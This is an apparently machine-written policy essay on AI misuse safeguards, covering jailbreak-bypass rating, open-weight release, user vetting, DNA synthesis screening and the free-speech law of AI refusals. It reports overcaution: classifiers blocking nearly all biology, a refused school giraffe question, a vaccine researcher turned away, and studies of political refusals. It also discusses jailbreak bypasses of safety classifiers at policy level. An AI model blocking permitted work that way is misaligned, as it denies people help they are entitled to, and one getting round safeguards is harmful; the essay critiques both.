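Biological bypasses would need different rules from cyber ones. An assessor can test in hours whether a weaker model finds the same software flaw, but the best laboratory trial of what novices gain from AI took eight weeks. Blocking a biological bypass also doesn't undo what someone has already learned through it. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to act before anyone has measured the capability gain, preferably by cutting off the model's biology answers and leaving the rest of it running.

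A scale is also of little use for bypasses that nobody reports. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 that lets researchers publish their findings once they agree the timing with the company. It covers only cyber bypasses, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Rival companies are more likely to adopt a scale from an industry body than one from Anthropic, but developers would still write the standard governments judge them by. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it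 by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Setting the bar in advance

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to bypasses. If so, a rule that any bypass requires withdrawal would eventually take every model off the market. The models that outsiders test most thoroughly would be withdrawn first, which would give companies good reason to keep testers away.

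Without an agreed standard, whoever has the power to withdraw a model decides when to do so. In June, the process involved a 90-minute deadline, a private letter and a restoration for reasons the government never properly explained. Other developers cannot tell from this what they must fix before a release, and a hospital's security team cannot know whether the tool it relies on will be available next week. Officials could also use a trivial bypass as an excuse to punish a company they disliked, or overlook a serious one in a company they favoured.

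A better policy would specify before release the response to each level of severity. Testers who work for neither the developer nor its competitors would confirm the level within days. Officials would need the power to pause a model during that testing, but the pause should have a fixed time limit, and they should have to publish their reasons afterwards with the technical details removed. Anthropic has offered some of this. It promised to give the government early access to its models and safeguards and to report significant bypasses quickly, and it called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. However, its promises are voluntary and do not bind its competitors.

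The response should also depend on the kind of harm. A routine repair is enough for a narrow cyber bypass that gives users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. A universal bypass that gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen would justify shutting off the affected part of the model within the hour, or the whole model if the developer could not isolate that part.

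## Should safeguards sit in the model, at the point of access, or in the physical world?

A developer can shut off a model's biology answers within the hour only if it runs the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded the weights, protection has to come from elsewhere. The table compares three places to put safeguards.

| Where the safeguard sits | What it can stop | Who bears the burden | How it fails |
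|---|---|---|---|
| In the model: refusals and classifiers | Dangerous requests to a model the developer hosts | Anyone whose honest question looks dangerous | Jailbreaks, and removal once the weights are public |
| At the point of access: vetting users | Use of the strongest abilities by people nobody has checked | Applicants, especially those without a well-known employer | Impostors, stolen accounts, and approved users who mean harm |
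| In the physical world: DNA screening, disease surveillance, software repair | Purchases of dangerous material, and much of the damage from an attack, whichever AI the attacker used | Suppliers, laboratories, software maintainers and taxpayers | Suppliers outside the rules, slow repairs, and attacks that need no purchase |

Physical safeguards suit biology better than cyber, because someone who wants to make a virus has to get genetic material, which gives a supplier the chance to notice. The nearest equivalent in cyber is for the target's owner to fix the flaw before an attacker can use it.

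### Open weights

Models with open weights are especially hard to safeguard because the developer cannot recall them, and users can train away the refusals and run the model without classifiers or monitoring. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that users can also add harmful abilities in secret. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to their own work, and standard tests often missed the damage.

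Licences are little help. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its open-weight models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

The dispute over open models is about the few that come close to the best closed ones. Many open models are too weak to add much risk. The website Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, and even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. Open models also let researchers study and adapt them freely, and let organisations run them without sending their data to a company.

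How far behind they are is uncertain. Epoch AI put the lag at six months to a year, an estimate that Zhang repeated in June 2026. If it still holds, a free equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, should appear between October 2026 and April 2027. But the estimate dates from 2025, and the lag can vary widely by task. In 2024 Epoch found lags of 5 to 22 months.

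The gap between open and closed models in biology has at times been very small. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Anthropic warned that year that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was outscoring Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but the comparison suggests that one company's precautions can quickly lose their value.

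Engineers are trying to build safeguards that keep working after a model is published. Some methods make the model resist retraining, some erase dangerous knowledge, and some lock the parameters so that only people with a key can modify them. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but early-stage, so a developer cannot yet rely on them when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model.

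### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed. They would match the form of release to the evidence that a model is safe:

- Open download for most models, after testing against the best current standards.
- Download by verified researchers only, for a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. They compare this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive health data with approved scientists.
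- A sandbox, in which researchers can experiment with a model on someone else's computers without receiving its weights.

Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. The proposal also allows for the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

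Verified download is the weakest tier because if one approved laboratory leaks a model's weights, the result is the same as a public release. That is worse than the theft of a health database, in which the people listed lose their privacy. If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% with 50 laboratories and over 99% with 500. A sandbox is therefore much better for a model whose release would be dangerous, although it limits what researchers can do and costs the developer money to run.

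The tiers also depend on tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Test results also depend on which attacker the testers have in mind, since a model that is useless to a student may be valuable to a trained team with money. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, including skills, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. That would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

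### Vetting users

Trusted access is more developed for cyber than for biology. Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners, is for organisations that look after important software.

Other security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, and teams can apply for the one that suits their work. All three include the company's most capable models, such as Mythos 5.1. The programme also offers classifiers that block less than those on Anthropic's public models, which block most cyber work. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, also gives vetted defenders help that the public cannot get.

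Biologists have had fewer options. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic considers research teams whose legitimate work its classifiers obstruct. It also ran a grant scheme for rare-disease research, with applications open until August, and said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. One example it gave was a small non-profit that studies genetic disorders affecting fewer than one person in 50,000. This is a good sign for small laboratories, but a laboratory should not have to work on a disease chosen by a company to have its case considered.

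Price is a separate barrier and an easier one to remove. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists around the world a one-year subscription, with standard seats free and higher-limit seats at $15 a month. These are ordinary subscriptions, so a virologist who gets one still faces the usual biology blocks.

Companies can more easily vet people who already have standing. A large university can vouch for its staff, while an independent researcher may have no institutional email address, compliance office or anyone to sign a form. A scientist in a country where the company does not offer its service cannot apply at all. When Mythos 5 returned in June, it went to American organisations, although hospitals and power companies elsewhere face the same attackers.

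Biology software raises the same problem. Scientists and officials are considering limits on who may use the most sensitive datasets and models, according to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*. Some researchers warn that badly designed limits would hurt poorly funded laboratories most, because they rely on open software to study and fight disease. Rosetta Commons is a community of scientists who develop protein-design software, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable because those laboratories often work where outbreaks begin.

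Good credentials are also weak evidence of good intentions. All five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September involved working scientists, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Vetting keeps out anonymous novices but admits trained people, whom current models seem to help most.

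A company should therefore check the project as well as the person, and keep monitoring accounts after approving them. It could treat applicants more fairly by accepting references from colleagues when an applicant has no famous employer, setting a deadline for its decisions and allowing appeals. It should also publish approval rates and waiting times by country and type of institution. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme mostly serves organisations that were already powerful.

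### Screening synthetic DNA

Scientists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a manufacturer, though some now make it in their own laboratory with a benchtop machine. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

For years, American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids could choose whether to screen orders. The US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). By late 2025, more than 30 leading suppliers, mostly American, had promised to screen. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, objected that a voluntary system puts responsible firms at a disadvantage because they pay for checks that their competitors skip.

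The Biden administration tried to solve this in 2024 by tying screening to federal research money. Its rules for suppliers were due to begin in April 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the framework. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but the new policy came out 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the new US policy on DNA screening in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at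 least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will write the standards and test whether suppliers and their software catch dangerous orders. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely certified their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

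It has several gaps, some of which scientists described to the journal *Science*, as 王 (2026) relates in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*:

- Private buyers. The rules don't cover companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost.
- Separate suppliers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about buyers who spread their orders among several firms, since a firm that checks only its own orders could miss the pattern.
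- Old machines. Many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it.
- Other methods. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it new.
- Money and permanence. NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding, and a later president could revise or drop the policy.

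AI biological design software can also produce sequences that standard screening fails to recognise, according to Rosetta Commons, although only some of the resulting proteins worked in laboratory tests. Google DeepMind has shown in principle that a design tool could put a hidden mark in the proteins it creates without harming their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents the mark as a way to make DNA suppliers more confident about what they are shipping. The mark would help only with tools that apply it, so a supplier could not treat an unmarked sequence as safe.

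Congress could close the largest gap by covering every supplier and every customer. It has two bipartisan bills before it, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. In June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The larger firms already pay for checks that others avoid, and the public benefits if every firm has to make them, even if the larger firms also hope to burden smaller rivals.

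The American policy does not bind a European laboratory that takes no American grants. The European Commission proposed its own screening duties in a draft Biotech Act in December 2025, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American effort with others in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. It suggests that the United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That incentive is weakest for suppliers with no interest in the American market, and an attacker would look for such a supplier.

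Screening by most suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose there are 100 suppliers, 80 of them screen, and 72 of those 80 would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who chose at random would have a 28% chance of success, but a buyer who knew which 28 would fill the order could succeed every time.

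For this reason Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it also keeps honest customers and journalists from finding out which suppliers are careless.

Screening also burdens honest scientists. Esvelt expects it to create a lot of new work for university biosafety staff. Sentinel Bio's goals include keeping DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers. But screening is narrower than a classifier that blocks a whole field, because a biologist can still ask, read and write anything and meets an obstacle only when buying material.

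### Catching outbreaks and repairing software

Some attacks will get past every form of prevention. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening as one part of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, finding who caused it, responding and recovering. Early detection, vaccines and hospital capacity help whether an epidemic began in a laboratory or in nature, so they are worth paying for even if AI-assisted bioterrorism never happens. Gronvall makes a similar case for spending more on vaccine research and hospitals.

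The United States is not well prepared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain threats. Surveillance also works only after people are infected, so it can limit a disaster but not prevent the first deaths.

In cyber, the best physical-world defence is to repair flaws before attackers find them, though Project Glasswing showed how slow this can be. Backups, paper records and manual controls, like hospital beds, limit the damage when prevention fails.

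### Stop the spread, or prepare for it?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists release a new pathogen or attack a power grid, and that one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks it is a mistake to try to keep such AI out of general circulation indefinitely.

Her argument rests on two trends in cost. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching an existing level of ability gets much cheaper. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $500 million to train this year and that the cost falls by two-thirds annually. Training a model with the same ability would cost about $56 million after two years and about $2 million after five. A rule that covered only training runs above $100 million would no longer apply to such a model after two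 years.

A government that wanted to control that ability permanently would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, something that needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later.

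Toner would use the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread, an "adaptation buffer", to prepare defences. For cyber, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, her suggestions include DNA screening, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, vaccine factories that can expand quickly, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

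She accepts some restriction. She thinks it is useful for companies to keep new models private for a time, with open equivalents following months or years later, because the delay lengthens the buffer. Tests of how much AI adds to an attacker's ability also help, because they give earlier warning. Her argument covers only misuse, and she doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

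The opposing case, which Toner summarises from a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is for governments to track advanced chips, developers to lock down the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards to stop the models from helping attackers. Supporters of strict limits can argue that adapting after the first engineered pandemic would be too late, and that a developer cannot take back weights it published too early. On this view, developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, although, as Krueger said, current tests cannot show that.

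Events so far partly support both arguments. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but maintainers had repaired only a small share of the reported open-source flaws by the time it ended. In biology, companies began adding special safeguards to their models in 2025. If open models trail those models by at most a year, open equivalents arrived during 2026, but the American screening policy does not take full effect until October 2027 and even then will not cover private buyers. Toner can fairly reply that governments wasted the buffer and should hurry. Her opponents can answer that governments are usually this slow, so it is a mistake to rely on them adapting quickly.

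Toner's approach fails if an ability spreads faster than people can build defences against it. She says this could happen if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, if infrastructure companies find their systems too hard to overhaul, or if several new dangers arrive within a year or two of each other.

Strict limits fail if one capable developer anywhere ignores them, or if the cost of matching a dangerous model falls far enough. Governments would then need an international agreement and close surveillance of ordinary computers to keep the limits working. Limits are much easier to justify as a way to give defenders time to prepare. A developer might hold back a model's weights until DNA screening covers every supplier, or until the owners of critical software have had a chance to fix the flaws the model finds. A delay "until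 it is safe" could last forever, but a delay tied to a particular defence gives everyone a reason to finish that defence.

A "minimum-viable" strategy combines elements of both. It would start with controls on the physical steps an attacker cannot avoid, such as obtaining DNA, specialised equipment and controlled materials. These controls work whether the AI is open or closed, and even if someone defeats its safeguards. The strategy would also restrict models more tightly the harder their release is to reverse. A company can correct a mistake in a hosted service within hours, so it could release one on weaker evidence of safety than publishing the weights would require. Defenders would get dangerous capabilities first, with a plan for general release so that early access did not become permanently exclusive.

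The strategy also raises the question of whether a developer's own staff should use a model that the developer considers too dangerous for the public. If they do, the company pulls further ahead of everyone else, and outsiders have less chance to examine what is coming.

Safeguards in the physical world are currently the best of the three approaches for biology, because the evidence still suggests that the difficulty of the physical work stops most would-be attackers. They help less with cyber, where an attack may involve no purchase that anyone could screen. Cyber safeguards have to rely mostly on giving defenders early access and fixing vulnerabilities faster, and it is easier to justify delaying the release of a very capable hacking model's weights.

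Even in biology, the strategy works only if the dangerous steps stay visible and slow enough for someone to intervene. The benchtop machines already in laboratories are an early exception. If making a pathogen became cheap, quick and possible with ordinary equipment, supplier screening would achieve little, and governments would face much harsher choices, including intrusive surveillance of laboratories and homes.

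## Do limits on what AI will say restrict free inquiry?

DNA screening limits what a scientist can buy, while an AI model's refusal withholds an explanation. Critics often call such refusals censorship, a word that covers four situations that raise different legal questions.

| Who sets the limit | Free-speech question | US law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company chooses what its product answers | Do users have a right to an answer from a private company? | Settled: the Constitution gives them none |
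| Officials press a company to change its limits | Did they persuade the company or threaten it? | Settled that threats to suppress speech are unlawful, but users struggle to prove them |
| A law requires models to refuse | Is an AI's answer speech? | Unsettled: no appeals court has decided |
| A law forbids publishing a model | Are the model's weights speech? | Unsettled: appeals courts disagree about computer code |

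### Company choices and government pressure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, so a virologist whom Fable 5 refuses to help has no free-speech claim against Anthropic. The company may have a free-speech right of its own. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's selection of posts as expression. By September Barthold was working for NetChoice, the technology trade association in that case. At a panel in Congress that month, recorded by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took the narrower view that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive but a lot of it is not.

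Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose protected companies' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. If judges applied that distinction to chatbots, a company might have a stronger right to refuse a question than to answer it.

Officials may criticise a company's limits and try to persuade the company to change them, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. In *Murthy v. Missouri* that same year, it rejected a suit by two states and five social media users because they could not show that federal pressure had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. A blocked AI user would have the same difficulty, since outsiders rarely know why a company set a particular limit.

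Companies can more easily show what officials did to them. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the department had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that a separate designation still stands. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. The ruling therefore protects a developer that criticises the government, but it does not establish a constitutional right to run a particular classifier.

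No court ruled on the order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to apply that word when a user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from related sanctions powers. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

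### Is an AI's answer speech?

If a chatbot's answers are speech, a law that blocks answers on a particular subject would normally have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government would need a compelling purpose and would have to use the least restrictive way of achieving it. If the answers are not speech, legislatures have far more freedom. FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation, warned in a court brief that government would then have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

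FIRE was responding to the first major ruling on the question. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words but declined at that stage to hold that those words were protected speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, as *The Listener's First Amendment* explains.

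Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a person who means to communicate something. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited a case in which an appeals court dismissed the free-speech claim of Blackie, a talking cat, partly because a cat is not a person. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* similarly argues that a language model strings words together by probability and has no intent to communicate.

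Supporters of protection reply that listeners' rights matter even if the machine has none. Barthold told the panel in Congress that Aristotle, long dead, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans still have a right to read him. This is the better argument for free inquiry, because a reader can learn from, test and dispute a sentence whether or not anyone intended it. That argument would not make every limit unlawful. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who shares Barthold's view of users' rights, stressed at the same panel that the First Amendment has never been absolute.

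A Minnesota law on AI tools bars companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in September a federal judge refused to block the law. The Eighth Circuit paused it on 2 October during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). According to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), the appeal may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. But a fake nude has an identifiable victim, so a ruling for Minnesota would not show that a state could forbid AI from answering questions about viruses.

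Private lawsuits could restrict AI before any statute does. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Free Speech Center expects that broad liability for harmful advice would lead developers to restrict some of the information users find most useful.

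### Weapons information and computer code

Since 1999, US federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending that they use it for a violent federal crime, or knowing that they plan to. This test of intent or knowledge suits a person instructing an accomplice much better than a company whose model answers millions of strangers.

Courts have never settled whether the government can stop a publisher that has no criminal purpose. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it without access to secret documents. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, and he barred publication. About six months later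 a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

Warren's reasoning resembles the modern argument about uplift. Much of Morland's information was public, and the feared danger came from putting it together, which language models also do well. The outcome shows that a ban on one publisher achieves little when someone else can work out the same thing.

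Publishing a model also raises the question of whether computer code is speech. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software converts it into object code, which a computer can run. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed three older decisions and issued its own.

| Case | What someone wanted to publish | What the appeals court decided |
|---|---|---|
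| *Bernstein*, 1999 | A professor's encryption code, which needed a government licence | Source code is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas |
| *Junger*, 2000 | Another professor's encryption code | The First Amendment protects source code in general, though government can regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough reason |
| *Corley*, 2001 | Code that unlocks DVDs | Code can be speech between programmers, but Congress can restrict it because of what it makes a computer do |
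| *Defense Distributed*, 2026 | Computer files for 3D-printed guns | The First Amendment covers code only if a particular use of it expresses ideas, and the publisher had not shown that |

The court that decided *Bernstein*, which is often cited for the rule that "code is speech", withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The Third Circuit rejected a blanket rule, noting that nobody has a right to rob a bank just because robbing one is instructive. Judges must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and why.

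Model weights don't fit neatly into these categories. They resemble object code because nobody can read them as text, but researchers also publish them so that colleagues can study how a model works. Under the Third Circuit's test, those researchers would have a better claim to free-speech protection than a company that released the same weights purely as a product. Under *Corley*, the government might be able to restrict a model because of what it can do, even if the model counted as speech. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the gun-file publisher Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts. New Jersey, whose law the publisher is challenging, filed its opposition on 25 November.

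### Europe's right to receive information

European law explicitly protects the listener. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority", and Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same guarantee. Governments can limit this freedom for reasons such as national security, public safety and health, but each limit must be based in law and proportionate.

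In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 because a Turkish court, in trying to block one illegal website, had cut off every site hosted on the same Google service, including a doctoral student's academic pages. A law that made developers block all biology questions to stop a few dangerous ones would be open to the same objection.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives a user much less help against a company than against a state. States sometimes have a duty to protect expression from private interference. But in *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by campaigners whom a private shopping centre had turned away, partly because they had other ways to reach the public. A chatbot company could similarly argue that its users can turn to libraries and competing models.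 How a court would apply these principles to an AI refusal is unsettled.

### The case for openness

Most AI refusals are lawful, but they may still be bad for public knowledge. A growing number of people ask an AI before opening a book, and some ask instead of opening one. For them, a refusal is much like a librarian removing a volume from the shelf. It may be worse, because someone new to a subject may not realise how much an evasive answer left out, whereas they could see a gap in a catalogue.

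A few companies also make these decisions for very many people, none of whom voted for the rules. If the three or four leading developers block the same subject, it disappears from the most capable tools almost everywhere at once, whereas a book dropped by one town's library may still be available in the next town. This matters most in fields such as virology, where citizens have to judge whether governments and laboratories are taking reasonable risks.

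Developers have an incentive to keep widening the blocked categories, because a company may face a lawsuit or a scandal over a dangerous answer, but few people hear about the useful answers it withholds. Anthropic's classifiers covered a narrow set of bioweapons questions before Fable 5, and almost all of biology when that model came out. Officials could also put a system built for pathogens to other uses. EFF warns that, without constitutional protection for chatbot output, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

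Policy and history are hard to discuss without touching on technique. A historian of the Soviet biological weapons programme uses many of the same words as someone who wants to copy it. A voter deciding whether to support DNA screening has to understand roughly what an attacker could buy. A classifier that reacts to the name of a pathogen will block the historian and the voter along with the attacker, which will hinder debate about the danger.

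### A tutor and a book

Defenders of safeguards reply that an AI model, unlike a book, can adapt its advice to one reader's problem and equipment. They argue that when a model refuses to act as a personal tutor in weapons work, the same books remain available to everyone.

US courts have drawn a similar line between ideas and tools. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court refused to hold the publisher liable because it considered the book pure thought and expression. It contrasted the book with an aeronautical chart, which it likened to a compass because pilots use it as a technical tool. A chatbot can resemble the book when it recounts the history of smallpox and the chart when it corrects a laboratory procedure, sometimes within one conversation.

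The range of blocked subjects can be small, and developers can narrow it, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August. But virology and the other subjects that stayed blocked make up most of a virologist's work, even though they are a small part of what the public asks about biology.

The last part of the reply is that the facts remain available in journals, libraries and search engines. This weakens the comparison with censorship, but it also weakens the case for blocking, because a refusal prevents little harm if an attacker can easily find the same information elsewhere. If the information is hard to find elsewhere, the refusal also keeps it from students. A company therefore cannot consistently claim that a refusal does the public almost no harm and also deprives an attacker of vital help.

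The reply is stronger if the block covers only the help a model adds, not the underlying facts. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding each answer without AI takes two extra hours. A student with one question loses two hours, while an attacker with 500 questions loses 1,000, which might be enough to make the attack fail. But a scientist developing a vaccine may also have 500 questions, so the burden falls mainly on professionals and much less on public debate. And the block won't delay the attacker if a competitor's model answers all 500 questions.

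### What models refuse to discuss

Researchers have found that some models refuse political requests, and not only because the requests look dangerous. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how Chinese models treated political and non-political requests of similar severity, and had the models classify the political ones. Three models refused 127 of the 618 requests they had themselves labelled "non-mobilizing", or 20.6%. DeepSeek had the highest rate and Kimi the lowest, while a fourth model, Doubao, often would not classify the political requests. The 20.6% figure is provisional because the labels come from a test in Chinese and the refusals from a test in English.

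*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that models refuse politically sensitive prompts inconsistently. It warns that selective refusals may reflect cultural or corporate biases, and calls for companies to be more open about how they moderate their models.

Models also differ in how they refuse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined difficult requests on subjects including biological risks, cybersecurity and politics. OpenAI's o3 flatly refused requests significantly more often than other models, while Claude models tended to include at least some explanation. Some refusals were clear mistakes. The researchers selected cases where models disagreed, so the results don't show how often models refuse ordinary users.

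These studies provide good evidence that companies' choices affect which public questions a model will discuss, but much less about whether biological and cyber safeguards block discussion of policy as well as technical information. In the small test, Fable 5 refused a school question about giraffes, which shows that its first classifier reacted to a whole subject. However, the test used exam questions, not policy debates.

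A better test would compare how often a model refuses different questions about the same pathogen. For anthrax, the questions might cover the accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, whether governments should fund research on the bacterium, and a laboratory procedure. If the model refused all three equally often, its safeguard would be blocking the whole topic. A cyber version could ask about the law on disclosing software flaws and the history of a well-known attack, and then request working attack code. Developers could run the test before each release and publish the results without revealing the technical questions.

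Blocking technical help can hinder legitimate research, as one vaccine researcher found. After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease, Nigeria's government called on researchers to develop vaccines. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help choosing parts of the virus for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated some of the work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek gave substantially more help, and the researcher used it to finish the design and prepare for laboratory work.

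This is one person's account, it omits the exact prompts and model versions, and the vaccine is still untested. ChatGPT and Claude may have been right to refuse, because choosing viral sequences can be dual-use work. But the two refusals seem to have changed only which company's model the researcher used. The researcher, who supports biosecurity safeguards, questioned whether the refusals had reduced any risk and worried that the burden falls more heavily on people who study diseases in poorer countries.

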